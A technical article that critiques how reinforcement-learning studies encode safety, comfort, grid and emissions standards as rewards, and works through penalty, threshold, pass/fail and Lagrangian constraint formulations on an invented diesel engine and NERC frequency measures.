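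A robot study also changed the protocol, with more serious consequences. In *Safety-Driven Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework for Cobots*, Abbas, Mehak and colleagues (2024) trained a robot arm to grasp a cube, and took a speed of 250 millimetres per second from ISO 10218, the safety standard for industrial robots. In the 2011 edition, which they cite, tool speed must not exceed this limit at any time while the robot is in its reduced-speed mode, for example when a technician is programming it from close by. The researchers instead penalised the agent for exceeding the limit at the moment of a collision, so it could swing the arm past someone's head at twice that speed without incurring this penalty. A separate penalty covered the speed of the joints, but it used a different limit.

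The reward for a grid controller from July 2026 matches its standard less closely. *Generative Autonomous Grid Control* (Shamseldein, 2026) describes this reward as aligning the agent with BAL-003, a standard from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC). North American grids run at 60 hertz, and the frequency drops when a power station fails. BAL-003 (*Frequency Response and Frequency Bias Setting*) requires each balancing authority, the organisation that matches supply and demand in one area, to help stop the drop.

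Each year, NERC selects a set of frequency disturbances. For each one, the authority compares the power flowing across its borders in roughly the 16 seconds before the event with the flow about 20 to 52 seconds after it, and divides the change in power by the change in frequency. If the frequency falls by 0.05 hertz and the area's net exports rise by 40 megawatts, the response is 80 megawatts per 0.1 hertz, which NERC writes as −80 because exports rise as frequency falls. The median of the authority's values for the year must be at least as strong as its obligation.

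The obligation can also change each year, because NERC recalculates the target for the whole interconnected grid annually. Each authority's obligation is a share of that target, in proportion to its annual generation and consumption. BAL-003 also restricts cherry-picking. An authority may leave out an event only if the event's data are corrupt or the authority's control system was unavailable. With one exception, if it makes a correction for one event, it must make the same correction for all the year's events.

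Shamseldein's reward contains none of this. Every tenth of a second, it penalises generating costs, overloaded lines, abnormal voltages, the current deviation from 60 hertz, and the *area control error*. Area control error is the gap between an area's planned and actual exchange of power, with a correction for frequency. BAL-003 tells authorities which frequency setting to use when they calculate this error, but does not limit it. NERC judges it under other measures, called CPS1 and BAAL.

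The timing differs too. BAL-003 mostly measures the automatic reaction of generators in the first minute, while Shamseldein designed the controller for the slower adjustment that supplements that reaction. Penalising momentary deviations may be a sensible way to train such a controller, but the reward does not implement BAL-003, and a reviewer who trusted the citation would wrongly believe that the agent had trained on a legal requirement.

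The reward's units also need checking, because the frequency deviation, in hertz, and the area control error, in megawatts, both have a weight of 1.0. Unless the code rescales them, the agent is penalized no more for a deviation of 0.6 hertz, which is enough to start cutting off customers in this simulation, than for an error of 0.6 megawatts, which is trivial on a regional grid.

### When the formula is right and the input is wrong

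Zaregarizi and Yavari (2026), in *PIRS*, present a harder case, because they implemented the official formula in full. They trained an agent to manage the energy use of five simulated houses. For comfort they used the *predicted mean vote* from ISO 7730, which estimates how a large group of people would rate the temperature of a room on a scale from −3 (cold) to +3 (hot). It needs the air temperature, the heat radiating from surrounding surfaces, air speed, humidity, and people's activity and clothing. The comfort part of the reward is

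$$r_{\text{comfort}} = 1 - \frac{|\text{PMV}|}{3}$$

so that a vote of 0 earns the full point.

The researchers assumed almost still air, light activity, and heavier clothing in winter. These assumptions are defensible, since nobody measures what every resident is wearing. But the version of the simulator they used did not provide the indoor air temperature, so they used the outdoor temperature instead. On a winter night, the formula therefore estimates comfort as if residents were sitting outside in indoor clothes. In the 2005 edition of ISO 7730, which the researchers cite, the formula is intended for air between 10 and 30 °C, and winter weather in much of North America is colder than that.

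The substitution also affects learning, because the agent can't raise a comfort score that depends on the outdoor temperature. No battery or air conditioner can change the weather. Zaregarizi and Yavari disclose the substitution and recommend treating the result as a proxy. They argue that it is acceptable because the agent's actions and the heating and cooling system link outdoor conditions to indoor ones. But although outdoor temperature affects the house, cooling the house does not change the outdoor temperature in the formula, so the agent earns no comfort reward for doing it.

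The PIRS results do not settle whether the ISO formula helps. With identical weights, PIRS did slightly worse than a hand-made comfort reward on all five reported measures, none of which was comfort. With PIRS, for example, electricity cost 15% more than under a simple rule-based controller; with the hand-made reward, it cost 11% more. PIRS clearly beat two cruder rewards, but these also gave less weight, or none, to electricity prices and the grid, which could explain the gap.

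PIRS therefore uses the exact equation from ISO 7730 but does not follow the standard. A reviewer has to trace every input of the formula back to the variable in the code that supplies it to catch this.

### Standards with no usable quantity

Some standards contain no measure that a program could compute at each step. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, looked for industry standards that could support rewards for self-driving cars. They conclude that two safety standards, ISO 26262 and SOTIF, do not define safety in a way that a reward could use. Both mainly describe how engineers should find and control hazards during development.

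For comfort, they did find a standard with a measurable quantity, the vibration that reaches a passenger's spine. They reject it as impractical because the result depends on the passenger's age, height and time in the car, and because passengers change or may be absent. This seems too strict. A designer could assume a typical passenger, much as PIRS assumes typical clothing, and state that assumption. The better reason to reject the standard is that spinal vibration leaves out much of what makes a ride unpleasant, such as hard braking.

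### What a tested protocol provides and a simulator loses

An official protocol gives the designer a measurement whose errors are known. Technicians calibrate an exhaust analyser by checking it against bottled gas of known concentration. Laboratories determine the test's repeatability by testing the same car several times and seeing how much the results vary. Suppose repeat tests of one car typically differ by 5 milligrams per kilometre. If a new controller scores 75 and the old one 77 in a single test of each, the difference is no evidence of an improvement, though a designer who didn't know the test's repeatability might mistake it for one.

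A simulator can be consistently wrong, and this is easy to miss because it gives the same answer every time it receives the same inputs. Nobody knows how large the error is until someone compares the simulator's output with the real measurement.

A simulation can also remove what a standard is about. Shamseldein's simulator forces supply to equal demand at every step, so the frequency hardly differs between controllers. The lowest frequency averaged 59.407 hertz under both the trained agent and the conventional controller. BAL-003 concerns what happens when supply suddenly falls short of demand, and an agent can learn little about that from a simulation that keeps correcting the shortfall. The main reported result is a cut of more than 99% in accumulated area control error, but that error was already close to zero, and Shamseldein concedes that the percentage could mislead on its own.

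The robot study had a different problem, which only appeared on real hardware. In simulation, without obstacles, the safety reward reduced the average speed at collision from 0.439 to 0.231, apparently in metres per second, which is just under the figure of 250 millimetres per second. Abbas and colleagues then moved the trained agents to a real arm, ran 20 tests and measured the force of collisions instead of their speed. With the safety reward, the average force was slightly higher, at 37.1 newtons against 34.9, and violations of the joint speed limit rose from 0.2 to 1.05 per test. With an obstacle, both results were even worse for the safety reward, although the arm collided less often.

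The researchers attribute this to the simulator's physics engine, which calculates contact forces poorly. Twenty tests are too few to be sure. But they measured a different quantity when they changed robots, so their real-world data cannot show whether the arm stayed within 250 millimetres per second at collision, the only number they took from the standard.

A designer can recover part of the accuracy lost in simulation by running a few controllers through the official test and comparing the results with the simulated ones. If the simulator underestimates emissions by 10% under all conditions, the error is easy to correct. An error that varies with the operating conditions is more dangerous, because training favours whatever scores well, and the agent may settle on the conditions where the simulator underestimates emissions most.

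## Turning a legal limit into a reward term

Both diesel projects described earlier penalized the agent equally for every gram of NOx and left the legal limit out of the reward. A designer who wants the limit to shape training can include it in at least four ways: as a penalty proportional to emissions, a penalty on the excess above the limit, a flat penalty for breaking it, or a constraint. These formulas can lead to very different emissions, even with the same limit and engine.

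### An invented engine

The example in this section is invented, except for the European limit of 80 milligrams per kilometre and the length of the laboratory test, taken here as 23.25 kilometres. Over that distance the limit allows 1.86 grams of NOx. The engine can emit any amount $x$ up to 6 grams, and its cleaner settings burn more fuel: emitting $x$ grams of NOx costs $36/x$ grams of extra fuel. To keep the arithmetic simple, the agent picks $x$ once for the whole drive. (A real controller acts many times a second, which makes a limit on a long average harder to use.)

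| NOx over the test (g) | NOx (mg/km) | Extra fuel (g) | Extra fuel per further gram of NOx removed (g) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | 258 | 6.0 | 1.0 |
| 3.0 | 129 | 12.0 | 4.0 |
| 2.0 | 86 | 18.0 | 9.0 |
| 1.86 | 80 | 19.4 | 10.4 |
| 1.5 | 65 | 24.0 | 16.0 |

The last column is the steepness of the fuel curve, $36/x^2$, at each point. The first reductions in emissions use little extra fuel, and later ones use more and more. An agent that only saves fuel will emit the full 6 grams.

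### A proportional penalty

The simplest form charges the agent $\lambda$ for each gram:

$$r = -\frac{36}{x} - \lambda x$$

The agent keeps cutting NOx as long as the next small cut gains more reward from the lower penalty than it loses from the extra fuel. It stops where $36/x^2 = \lambda$, which gives $x = 6/\sqrt{\lambda}$. With $\lambda = 4$ it emits 3.0 grams, or 129 milligrams per kilometre (mg/km). Emissions fall to 2.0 grams (86 mg/km) with $\lambda = 9$ and 1.5 grams (65 mg/km) with $\lambda = 16$.

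So $\lambda$ is the most extra fuel, in grams, that the agent will burn to avoid emitting one gram of NOx. With $\lambda = 9$, the trained car narrowly fails the test, but the reward doesn't show this because the number 80 isn't in the formula.

A penalty coefficient of 10.4 would put emissions exactly at the limit, but only for this engine. If a heavier car needs $50/x$ grams of extra fuel, it emits 2.19 grams at the same coefficient, or 94 milligrams per kilometre, which is over the legal limit.

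Kampmeier and colleagues used a reward of this form for a diesel engine, with a penalty per gram of NOx. Their best agent emitted 1.05 grams of NOx over a 431-second stretch of the European cycle, or roughly 230 milligrams per kilometre. That is the NOx leaving the engine, before the catalyst, so it does not show whether the car would pass. The agent also produced higher momentary peaks of NOx than the manufacturer's calibration, but offset them with lower emissions elsewhere in the drive. Both a penalty per gram and a legal limit on the total allow this.

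For some engines, no penalty weight makes the optimiser settle at the limit. *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) gives a small mathematical example in which every weight below 1 makes the optimiser ignore the limit, while every weight above 1 drives the limited quantity to zero. This happens when compromises perform poorly compared with the extremes. An engine with one economical mode, one clean mode and few good settings in between could behave the same way.

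Ramirez and colleagues also object that using a penalty weight weakens accountability. Raising a limit from 80 to 90 is a visible change that someone has to defend, whereas lowering $\lambda$ from 11 to 8 also relaxes the requirement but looks like routine tuning. This is a good argument against using a penalty weight to enforce a law. It matters less when the designer has evidence of the harm each gram does and wants the agent to weigh that harm against fuel use, because a penalty weight is then the right tool.

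### A penalty above the limit

The next form charges only for the excess:

$$r = -\frac{36}{x} - \lambda \max(0,\; x - 1.86)$$

Above the limit, the agent faces the same trade-off as before, so a slope of $\lambda = 4$ still leaves it at 3.0 grams. At the limit of 1.86 grams, a further cut takes 10.4 grams of fuel per gram of NOx. Any slope of at least 10.4, whether 11 or 1,000, therefore brings the agent down to exactly 1.86 grams. It stops there because the penalty is gone and a cleaner setting would only waste fuel.

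Economists call 10.4 the *shadow price* of the limit, meaning the fuel the engine would save, per gram, if the limit were slightly looser. The designer only has to exceed this figure, not know it exactly, so this form is much easier to set than a proportional penalty.

The drawback is that the agent has no reason to go below the limit, even when doing so takes little extra fuel. Suppose a new catalyst reduces the extra fuel to $9/x$. Under the threshold penalty, the agent still emits 1.86 grams and uses the whole improvement to save fuel. Under a proportional penalty of 10.4, it would cut its emissions to 0.93 grams. Regulators who tighten limits as technology improves want those improvements to reduce emissions, but an agent trained on today's limit will use them only to save fuel.

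*Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?* (Chen, Mohorčič and colleagues, 2026) tested the shadow-price rule on the heating and cooling of simulated buildings. The controller had to keep every zone within a comfortable temperature band, and the costs were energy and carbon. It used no learning. At each step, it predicted the next temperature with a model and calculated the best action, either treating the comfort band as a strict constraint or penalizing how far temperatures strayed outside it.

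On 30 training scenarios, penalty weights of 100,000 and 10,000 scored within 0.2% of the strict constraint. A weight of 3,000 lowered energy and carbon costs by 3% but led to about six times the discomfort, and at 1,000 the controller almost ignored comfort. The weight of 10,000, the best on the training buildings, did 3.9% worse than the constraint on 48 new buildings and 11.6% worse in Phoenix, because the shadow price varies with the building and the climate. The heavier car in the invented example has the same problem. Its shadow price is 14.5, so a slope of 11, which was enough for the first car, leaves it at 92 milligrams per kilometre.

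A very steep slope can remedy this, but it can also make learning unstable. According to *CSPO* (2026), a paper on constrained training, large penalties amplify the noise in an agent's updates and can make it overcautious. Designers often square the excess to get a smooth curve, but a smooth penalty generally brings the agent to the limit only as the penalty's weight goes to infinity. On the invented engine, a squared penalty with a weight of 100 leaves the agent at 1.91 grams, or 82 milligrams per kilometre, because the penalty is so shallow near the limit that the last small excess barely reduces the reward.

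### A pass/fail penalty

A law usually treats a product as either compliant or not, so it is tempting to copy that directly:

$$r = \begin{cases} -36/x & \text{if } x \le 1.86 \\ -36/x - P & \text{if } x > 1.86 \end{cases}$$

If the agent complies, its best choice is to emit 1.86 grams, which burns 19.4 grams of extra fuel. If it breaks the limit, the penalty $P$ is the same however far it goes, so it may as well emit the full 6 grams and burn 6 grams of extra fuel. Breaking the limit therefore saves 13.4 grams of fuel. The agent emits 6 grams, more than three times the limit, when $P$ is below 13.4, and stays at 1.86 when $P$ is above it.

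Setting a pass/fail penalty too low is therefore more dangerous than setting a threshold slope too low. A threshold slope of 9 leaves the engine at 2.0 grams, slightly over the limit, while a pass/fail penalty of 13 produces the dirtiest engine available.

A fixed penalty for exceeding the limit is also hard to learn from. An agent emitting 5 grams that tries 4 grams instead gets the same penalty and burns more fuel, so its reward falls even though its emissions have improved. It discovers the benefit of complying only if it happens to get below the 1.86-gram limit. *Multi-agent Robust and Optimal Policy Learning for Data Harvesting* (2025) describes an experiment with this difficulty, in which agents had to collect data and then reach set end points. With a large penalty for failing, meant to make them finish, they took 106 steps on average. They took 28 with no penalty and 18 with a penalty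 whose weight adapted during training.

### A constraint

The other forms all add something to the reward that the agent can trade against fuel. A *constrained Markov decision process* keeps the limited quantity separate. A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical description of a reinforcement-learning task, with its states, actions and rewards. The constrained version adds a second running total, called the cost, and a limit $d$ on it. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, write the task as

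$$\max_{\pi} \; J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d$$

where $J(\pi)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ and $J_C(\pi)$ is its expected total cost. For the invented engine, the return is minus the extra fuel, the cost is grams of NOx, and $d$ is 1.86.

Two details in this definition affect whether $d$ is equivalent to the legal limit. The limit applies to an expected value, so individual drives may exceed it. The usual definition also discounts later costs, like later rewards, so with a discount factor below 1 the total is not the mass a laboratory would measure. For a limit on total mass, the designer should leave the cost undiscounted.

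The most common way to solve such a problem is the *Lagrangian method*. Training uses a penalty of $\lambda(x - L)$, where $L$ is the limit, but $\lambda$ is no longer fixed. After each round of training, the program updates it:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(x - L)\big)$$

Here $\eta$ is a step size. The multiplier $\lambda$ rises while the agent breaks the limit and falls, though never below zero, while the agent is under it. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes $\lambda$ as a learned penalty for violations.

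On the invented engine with $\eta = 2$, the multiplier starts at 0 and the agent emits 6 grams. That is 4.14 grams over the limit, so the multiplier rises to 8.28 and the agent then emits 2.09 grams. The next rounds give 2.03 and 1.99 grams, and emissions gradually approach 1.86 grams as the multiplier settles near 10.4, the shadow price, which the method finds automatically. For the heavier car, the multiplier would settle near 14.5 with the same settings.

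Every round in that sequence broke the limit, which is harmless in a simulation but may not be on a real engine. A larger step size gets below the limit sooner but overshoots. With $\eta = 5$, the multiplier jumps to 20.7 in one round, and the agent emits 1.32 grams of NOx but burns far more fuel than it needs to.

Real training is worse because an agent needs many updates to respond to a change in the multiplier. The multiplier keeps rising in the meantime, the agent then overreacts, and the two can swing back and forth. Stooke and colleagues observed such swings in simulated robots and reduced them by also making the multiplier respond to the current size of the violation and how fast it is changing. Engineers use the same three-part rule in thermostats and cruise control.

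A constraint can be combined with a fixed penalty. Suppose health evidence justifies a penalty of 4 grams of fuel per gram of NOx, regardless of the legal limit. The constraint's multiplier then settles near 6.4, bringing the total penalty to 10.4, and the engine emits 1.86 grams. If the evidence justifies a penalty of 16, the engine emits 1.5 grams, the multiplier falls to zero and the legal limit has no effect. Using both keeps the regulator's prohibition separate from the project's own judgement about what is good within the law.

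A constraint doesn't work, however, if no policy can satisfy it. If the invented engine had worn parts and could not get below 2.0 grams, the multiplier would keep rising after every round, and fuel would carry less and less weight in training. Ramirez and colleagues point out that a multiplier that never stops growing is a useful warning. The designer can then look for a mistake in the limit, the simulator or the hardware, whereas with a fixed penalty the agent would have broken the limit without warning.

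### Penalties and constraints compared

Ramirez and colleagues compared a fixed penalty weight with the Lagrangian method on a simple classifier, not a reinforcement-learning agent. The classifier's average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%. They tried 20 penalty weights spread over six orders of magnitude, and none brought the average within one percentage point of the target. When they used the same 20 values as step sizes for the multiplier, 15 did. The Lagrangian method produced a classifier with 84% accuracy, compared with 74% for the penalty weight that came closest to the target. They acknowledge that a finer search might have found a suitable weight, but each attempt requires another training run.

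Chen and colleagues also trained reinforcement-learning agents on their buildings, using a popular algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO). They compared a fixed penalty, a Lagrangian penalty and *projection*, which replaces each action that a model predicts will break the requirement with the nearest action that won't. After 3 million steps the averages, in thousandths per step, were:

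| Method | Discomfort | Total loss, including energy and carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty | 21.2 | 47.1 |
| Lagrangian penalty | 1.6 | 28.0 |
| Projection | 0.13 | 57.2 |

The most instructive result is that the learning agent failed with the fixed penalty even though the penalty's weight was about four times the shadow price. In theory, a weight above the shadow price makes compliance the best policy, and the controller that calculated its actions did well with the same penalty. The learning agent may have failed because all the zones in a building shared one reward, which made it hard to tell which zone had caused a violation. Training may still fail to find the best policy even when the penalty is large enough.

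The Lagrangian agent had the lowest total loss, but its discomfort was still about five times the tolerable level the researchers had set, and its multiplier was still growing. Projection kept discomfort low from the start but wasted more and more energy as training went on, and the researchers could not identify why. Each method had only two long runs, so the ranking could change with more.

The choice between a strict constraint and a penalty depends on how much the requirement matters. When Chen and colleagues re-scored their calculated controllers with very little weight on comfort, the penalty version beat the strict constraint by up to 28%, because perfect comfort was no longer worth what it took to achieve. That reasoning works for comfort but not for a legal limit, since a manufacturer may not exceed the NOx cap even if compliance is expensive.

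Constrained training has a mixed record on industrial tasks. *SafeOR-Gym* (Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues, 2025) tested five constrained algorithms on planning problems for which conventional optimisation software can calculate the best legal answer. The best agent came within about 11% of the optimum on a power-system expansion problem, without any violations. On a raw-material blending problem with an optimum of 1,800, all five agents earned practically nothing and still broke the rules.

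One agent in the power-system problem had a total cost of 19, far below the best legal cost of 268, but its violation score was 689,140. A reward better than any legal policy could earn shows that the agent broke a limit, but a reviewer can only recognise this if somebody has calculated the legal optimum.

### Limits in engine training

Recent work on engine control mostly uses penalties, sometimes with a separate safeguard. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning-based Control for Hydrogen Diesel Dual-Fuel Engines*, Sharma, Winkler and colleagues (2025) controlled an engine that burns hydrogen and diesel together. They recorded 85,000 engine cycles and trained a neural network to simulate the engine, with an error below 4.6% on unseen data. The reinforcement-learning agents then trained in this simulation, choosing how much of each fuel to inject and when to inject the diesel.

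Their reward mixed two of the forms above. It penalised the squares of NOx and soot at every level, so the agent always gained by emitting less, and added a large penalty for leaving a preset safe region. The researchers chose the bounds of that region from their knowledge of the engine, so the NOx bound was an engineering limit. They expressed it as a concentration in the exhaust, which has no direct equivalent in a law that sets limits in grams per kilometre or per unit of work.

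Sharma and colleagues trained one agent with the PPO algorithm and another with TD3, and gave the TD3 agent a looser NOx bound. The TD3 agent burned more diesel, while the PPO agent delivered the same power with more hydrogen. The researchers attribute the difference to the bounds, but the experiment cannot separate their effect from that of the learning algorithms.

The trained controller ran the real engine from a Raspberry Pi, a small hobby computer. It took 1 millisecond per decision, a sixth of the time needed by a comparable controller that recalculates the best action at every step. The researchers describe the agents as compliant on a simulated drive, but give no violation rate for the real engine.

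*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Emission Control in Diesel Engines* (Gordon, Norouzi and colleagues, 2022) uses a *safety filter*, a separate program that corrects an unsafe command before it reaches the engine. In simulation, the filter made no difference to the fully trained agent, which had learned to stay within the limits. But it was critical during training, when the agent might otherwise have violated the limits badly. This is a strong reason to have such a filter before training on real hardware, whichever reward the designer chooses.

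### Leaving a safety margin

Both a threshold penalty and a constraint push the agent right up to the limit, because every gram below it takes extra fuel. A measurement error can then put the real car over the limit. The usual solution is to train with a stricter limit, $L - m$, where $m$ is a safety margin.

The margin should be based on known errors. If the simulator may read 10% low, the agent has to train to a limit of 1.67 grams, or 72 milligrams per kilometre, to ensure the real figure stays below 80. On the invented engine, this burns about 2 more grams of fuel. It also raises the shadow price to 12.8, so a designer who adds a margin should check the threshold slope again, because a slope of 11 was steep enough for the legal limit but is too shallow for the stricter one.

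Random variation also requires a margin below the limit. An engine that averages the limit of 80 milligrams per kilometre will fail about half its tests. If its results vary with a standard deviation of 4 milligrams, lowering the average to 72 reduces the failures to roughly one in forty. When both kinds of error are present, the agent's training target needs to be about 65.

These margins work in the opposite direction to the conformity factors in European road tests, because they allow for a simulator that reads too low rather than an instrument that reads too high.

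A Lagrangian constraint especially needs a margin because it controls the average, and individual runs can be much worse. *Saute RL* (2022) reports that when a simulated car had to reach a goal under one Lagrangian method, the average safety cost was about 17, but the worst tenth of runs had costs of 51 or more. The paper's own method, which lets the agent observe how much of its safety budget remains, reduced the average to 0.2 with a slightly lower task score.

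Adding realistic noise to the simulated measurements, as Sharma and colleagues did, can make an agent keep a margin below the limit without being told to. Under a threshold penalty, an engine running exactly at the limit will have about half its noisy readings above it, so each extra gram raises the average penalty by half the slope. For the invented engine, the slope would have to exceed 20.8, twice the shadow price, before the agent moved below the limit.

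Even a generous margin covers only anticipated errors. Ramirez and colleagues warn that an agent that satisfies a constraint on its training data can still violate it on new data.

### When the official quantity is a poor teacher

The hypothetical agent finds the best setting immediately, but a real agent has to learn it from experience, and the quantity a regulator measures may be a poor signal to learn from.

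Schumacher, Adriano and Giese (2023), in *Challenges in Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning-based Traffic Signal Control*, wanted traffic lights that minimise carbon dioxide (CO2) emissions. Every five seconds, their agent chose which road at a simulated crossing got the green light. The agent was a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the future reward of each possible action. When the reward was based on the CO2 emission rate, the agent improved during the first simulated hour and then stopped improving. An agent rewarded for the cars' average speed ended up with lower CO2 emissions.

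An agent that had fully optimised the CO2 reward could hardly have emitted more CO2 than the speed agent, so the metric was sound and the learning must have failed. CO2 at a crossing depends on many things the lights do not control, such as how many cars arrive. The effect of a decision on CO2 may also appear much later, whereas speed responds to a green light within seconds.

Schumacher and colleagues distinguish two properties of a reward. It is *expressive* if it rises when the real goal improves, and *informative* if the agent can learn to score well on it. The CO2 reward was perfectly expressive but uninformative. The agent learned to score well on a reward for gentle braking, but higher scores went with higher emissions, perhaps because cars standing in a queue don't brake. An equal mix of queue length and braking worked best, although neither worked well alone.

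The study covers one crossing and one fairly basic learning algorithm, and each agent in the test of different weights trained for only about 30 simulated hours. A stronger algorithm might have learned from CO2 directly. But Mundane, Manoharan and Singh (2026), in *Momentum Based Reward Design for Low Emission Traffic Signal Control*, also found that rewarding speed worked well. Their speed agent produced 14.3 kilograms of CO2, compared with 16.8 for an agent that minimised queues and 28.4 for one that minimised waiting time, and it let the most cars through. They did not train an agent on CO2, so their result supports speed as a proxy but does not show that rewarding CO2 reductions would have worked worse. For a mix of cars, lorries, buses and motorcycles, they weighted the speed reward by vehicle mass, and it had almost no advantage over the best alternative.

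In other tasks, an emissions reward works well. Ou, Razzaque and colleagues (2026), in *Emission-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Sustainable Electric Vehicle Charging and Carbon Dioxide Reduction*, trained an agent to schedule 25 simulated car chargers, with penalties for carbon emissions, wasted renewable power and unmet demand. The agent cut emissions by up to 87% compared with uncontrolled charging. In this task, the agent's actions directly affect emissions, because the emissions in each 15-minute step equal the power drawn from the grid multiplied by the grid's carbon intensity at that moment. The agent also received forecasts of that intensity.

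Fuel injection gives fast feedback, more like charging than traffic lights, because a change in timing alters the NOx leaving the cylinder almost at once. Tailpipe NOx is harder to learn from because a catalyst that warms up slowly delays the effect. If an agent does not learn from the official quantity, the designer can train it on a faster signal, such as NOx before the catalyst, as long as the designer still uses the official quantity to choose which agent to keep.

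## Handling standards that average over hours, months or a whole test

A controller acts many times a second and receives a reward each time, but many standards apply only to an average. The European laboratory test produces a single NOx figure after half an hour, and one North American electricity standard produces a score covering 12 months.

A penalty proportional to emissions avoids the problem, because the penalties at each step add up to a penalty on the total. The problem arises when the reward uses the limit itself, because whether the next gram breaks the limit depends on how much has already been emitted.

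### Why the agent needs to know its past emissions

Reinforcement-learning algorithms normally assume that the current state contains everything relevant to predicting later states and rewards (the *Markov property*). A penalty for emitting more than 1.86 grams of NOx over a drive violates this assumption if the state contains only engine speed, pedal position and coolant temperature. Halfway through the drive, two cars can have the same readings although one has emitted 0.4 grams and the other 1.0. The same injection setting could keep the first car under the limit but put the second over it.

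In an invented example, a car's emissions in the first half of a drive are 0.4 grams on mild days and 1.0 gram on cold days, and the two kinds of day are equally common. In the second half, keeping emissions to $x$ grams uses $9/x$ grams of extra fuel. An agent that can't tell the two kinds of day apart has to use the same setting for both.

| Agent's policy in the second half | Total NOx, mild day (g) | Total NOx, cold day (g) | Average extra fuel (g) |
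|---|---|---|---|
| Knows its past emissions and uses what is left | 1.86 | 1.86 | 8.3 |
| Doesn't know, and stays legal every day | 1.26 | 1.86 | 10.5 |
| Doesn't know, and stays legal on average | 1.56 | 2.16 | 7.8 |

The last policy burns the least fuel, but on every cold day the car emits 93 milligrams per kilometre, against a limit of 80.

### Adding the remaining allowance to the state

The repair is to let the agent observe how much of the allowance is left. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, set out a general method for doing this. They add a variable $z$ to the state, which starts at the full allowance $d$ and shrinks with each step's cost $l_t$:

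$$z_0 = d, \qquad z_{t+1} = \frac{z_t - l_t}{\gamma_l}$$

Here $\gamma_l$ is a discount factor for the cost. They set it to 1 in their experiments, so for a NOx limit $z$ is the number of grams left. The agent receives its ordinary reward while $z$ is zero or more, but a fixed penalty replaces that reward at every step once $z$ is negative.

Including $z$ in the state restores the Markov property, so ordinary algorithms can solve the task. This is done in a wrapper around the simulator, so the learning algorithm doesn't change. The method also aims to keep every run within the allowance, which suits a certification test better than constraining the average across runs.

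Sootla and colleagues tested agents without the extra variable. When balancing a double pendulum, the agent became overcautious, left much of its allowance unused and performed far worse, like the second policy in the table. Leaving out the variable did little harm on a simpler task, swinging up a single pendulum from nearly the same position each time, because the remaining allowance at any moment was almost the same in every run. An engine agent that always trains on one test cycle from the same cold start is in a similar position, so its designer might not notice the missing variable until the car is driven under other conditions.

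The starting allowance can also vary during training. In the study, an agent trained with starting allowances drawn at random between 5 and 100 kept within allowances of 40 and 80 more reliably than agents trained only on 60. A designer could train one controller this way for countries with different limits.

The method does not prevent violations during training, and the size of the penalty has to be chosen carefully. Raising it from 0 to 100 reduced the number of runs that exceeded the allowance, but values of 10,000 and above made the results less reliable again. Like any pass/fail penalty, it also does not discourage further emissions once a car has used up its allowance, unless the designer adds a penalty for each gram of excess.

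### When the allowance can grow back

Sootla and colleagues assume that the cost of a step is never negative, so a run that has exceeded its allowance can never recover. This holds for grams of NOx over a test of fixed length, but not for a limit per kilometre on a drive of unknown length, because every kilometre adds another 80 milligrams to the allowance. A cold engine might emit 500 milligrams in the first kilometre and still finish the drive below the limit, but a rule that penalises the first overshoot would still penalise that drive.

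Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, handle averages of this kind. Their $z$ is the accumulated violation, which can fall as well as rise, and the reward at each step becomes

$$\tilde r_t = r_t + \Phi(z_t) - \Phi(z_{t+1})$$

The function $\Phi$ is zero while the agent has a surplus, curves upward as violations accumulate, and then rises linearly. The agent loses reward when it makes the running total worse and regains reward when it improves the total. Over a whole run, these losses and gains cancel, except for a final penalty $\Phi(z_{T+1})$ that depends only on the final total.

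They prove that the accumulated violation over $T$ steps grows roughly no faster than $\sqrt{T}$, so the bound on the average violation falls by about half when a run is four times as long. The proof covers tasks with a finite list of states and a known formula for each step's contribution to the total. They tested the method only on a small artificial problem of 32,000 steps, so it is still unproven on anything like an engine or a power grid.

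Discounting also causes problems with long averages. With one-minute steps and a discount factor of 0.999, a penalty a day away counts 24% as much as an immediate one, and a penalty a week away counts 0.004% as much. An agent could therefore use up a year's allowance in the first few weeks. Yu and colleagues avoid this by maximising the long-run average without discounting. A cruder solution is to divide the annual allowance into daily ones, which is stricter than the law but much easier to learn.

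### Two measures of a power grid's frequency

The best-documented case of agents trained on a long official average comes from electricity grids. A grid's frequency falls when supply is short and rises when there is a surplus, so each balancing authority runs *automatic generation control*, a program that repeatedly sends power stations new targets to keep the area control error (ACE) near zero. ACE is the gap between actual and planned power exchange, corrected for frequency.

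NERC's *Real Power Balancing Control Performance*, also known as BAL-001-2, judges ACE in two ways. Control Performance Standard 1 (CPS1) is an average over the preceding 12 months. For every minute, the authority calculates a compliance factor:

$$CF_{\text{minute}} = \frac{ACE}{-10B} \times \Delta F$$

$ACE$ and $\Delta F$, the frequency error in hertz, are averages over the minute. $B$ is the area's frequency bias setting, a negative number of megawatts per 0.1 hertz. The factor is positive when the area's error makes the frequency error worse, and negative when it helps to correct it. The score for the year is

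$$CPS1 = \left(2 - \frac{CF_{\text{12-month}}}{\varepsilon_1^2}\right) \times 100\%$$

An authority passes with 100% or more, so its average factor must not exceed $\varepsilon_1^2$. The constant $\varepsilon_1$ is 0.018 hertz for the eastern grid and 0.0228 hertz for the western one.

If an eastern area with a bias setting of −80 is 40 megawatts short while the frequency is 0.02 hertz low, its factor for that minute is 0.001, or 3.1 times the permitted average. If the area had a surplus of 40 megawatts instead, the factor would be −0.001, which would lower its average.

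The second measure, the Balancing Authority ACE Limit (BAAL), covers the short term. When the frequency is low, the limit is

$$BAAL_{\text{low}} = -10B\,(FTL_{\text{low}} - F_S) \times \frac{FTL_{\text{low}} - F_S}{F_A - F_S}$$

where $F_A$ is the actual frequency, $F_S$ is the scheduled frequency, and $FTL_{\text{low}}$ is a trigger frequency $3\varepsilon_1$ below schedule. A similar formula applies when the frequency is high. ACE may not be beyond the limit for more than 30 consecutive minutes. The area in the example may be up to 117 megawatts short when the frequency is 0.02 hertz low, but only 43 megawatts short when it is 0.054 hertz low.
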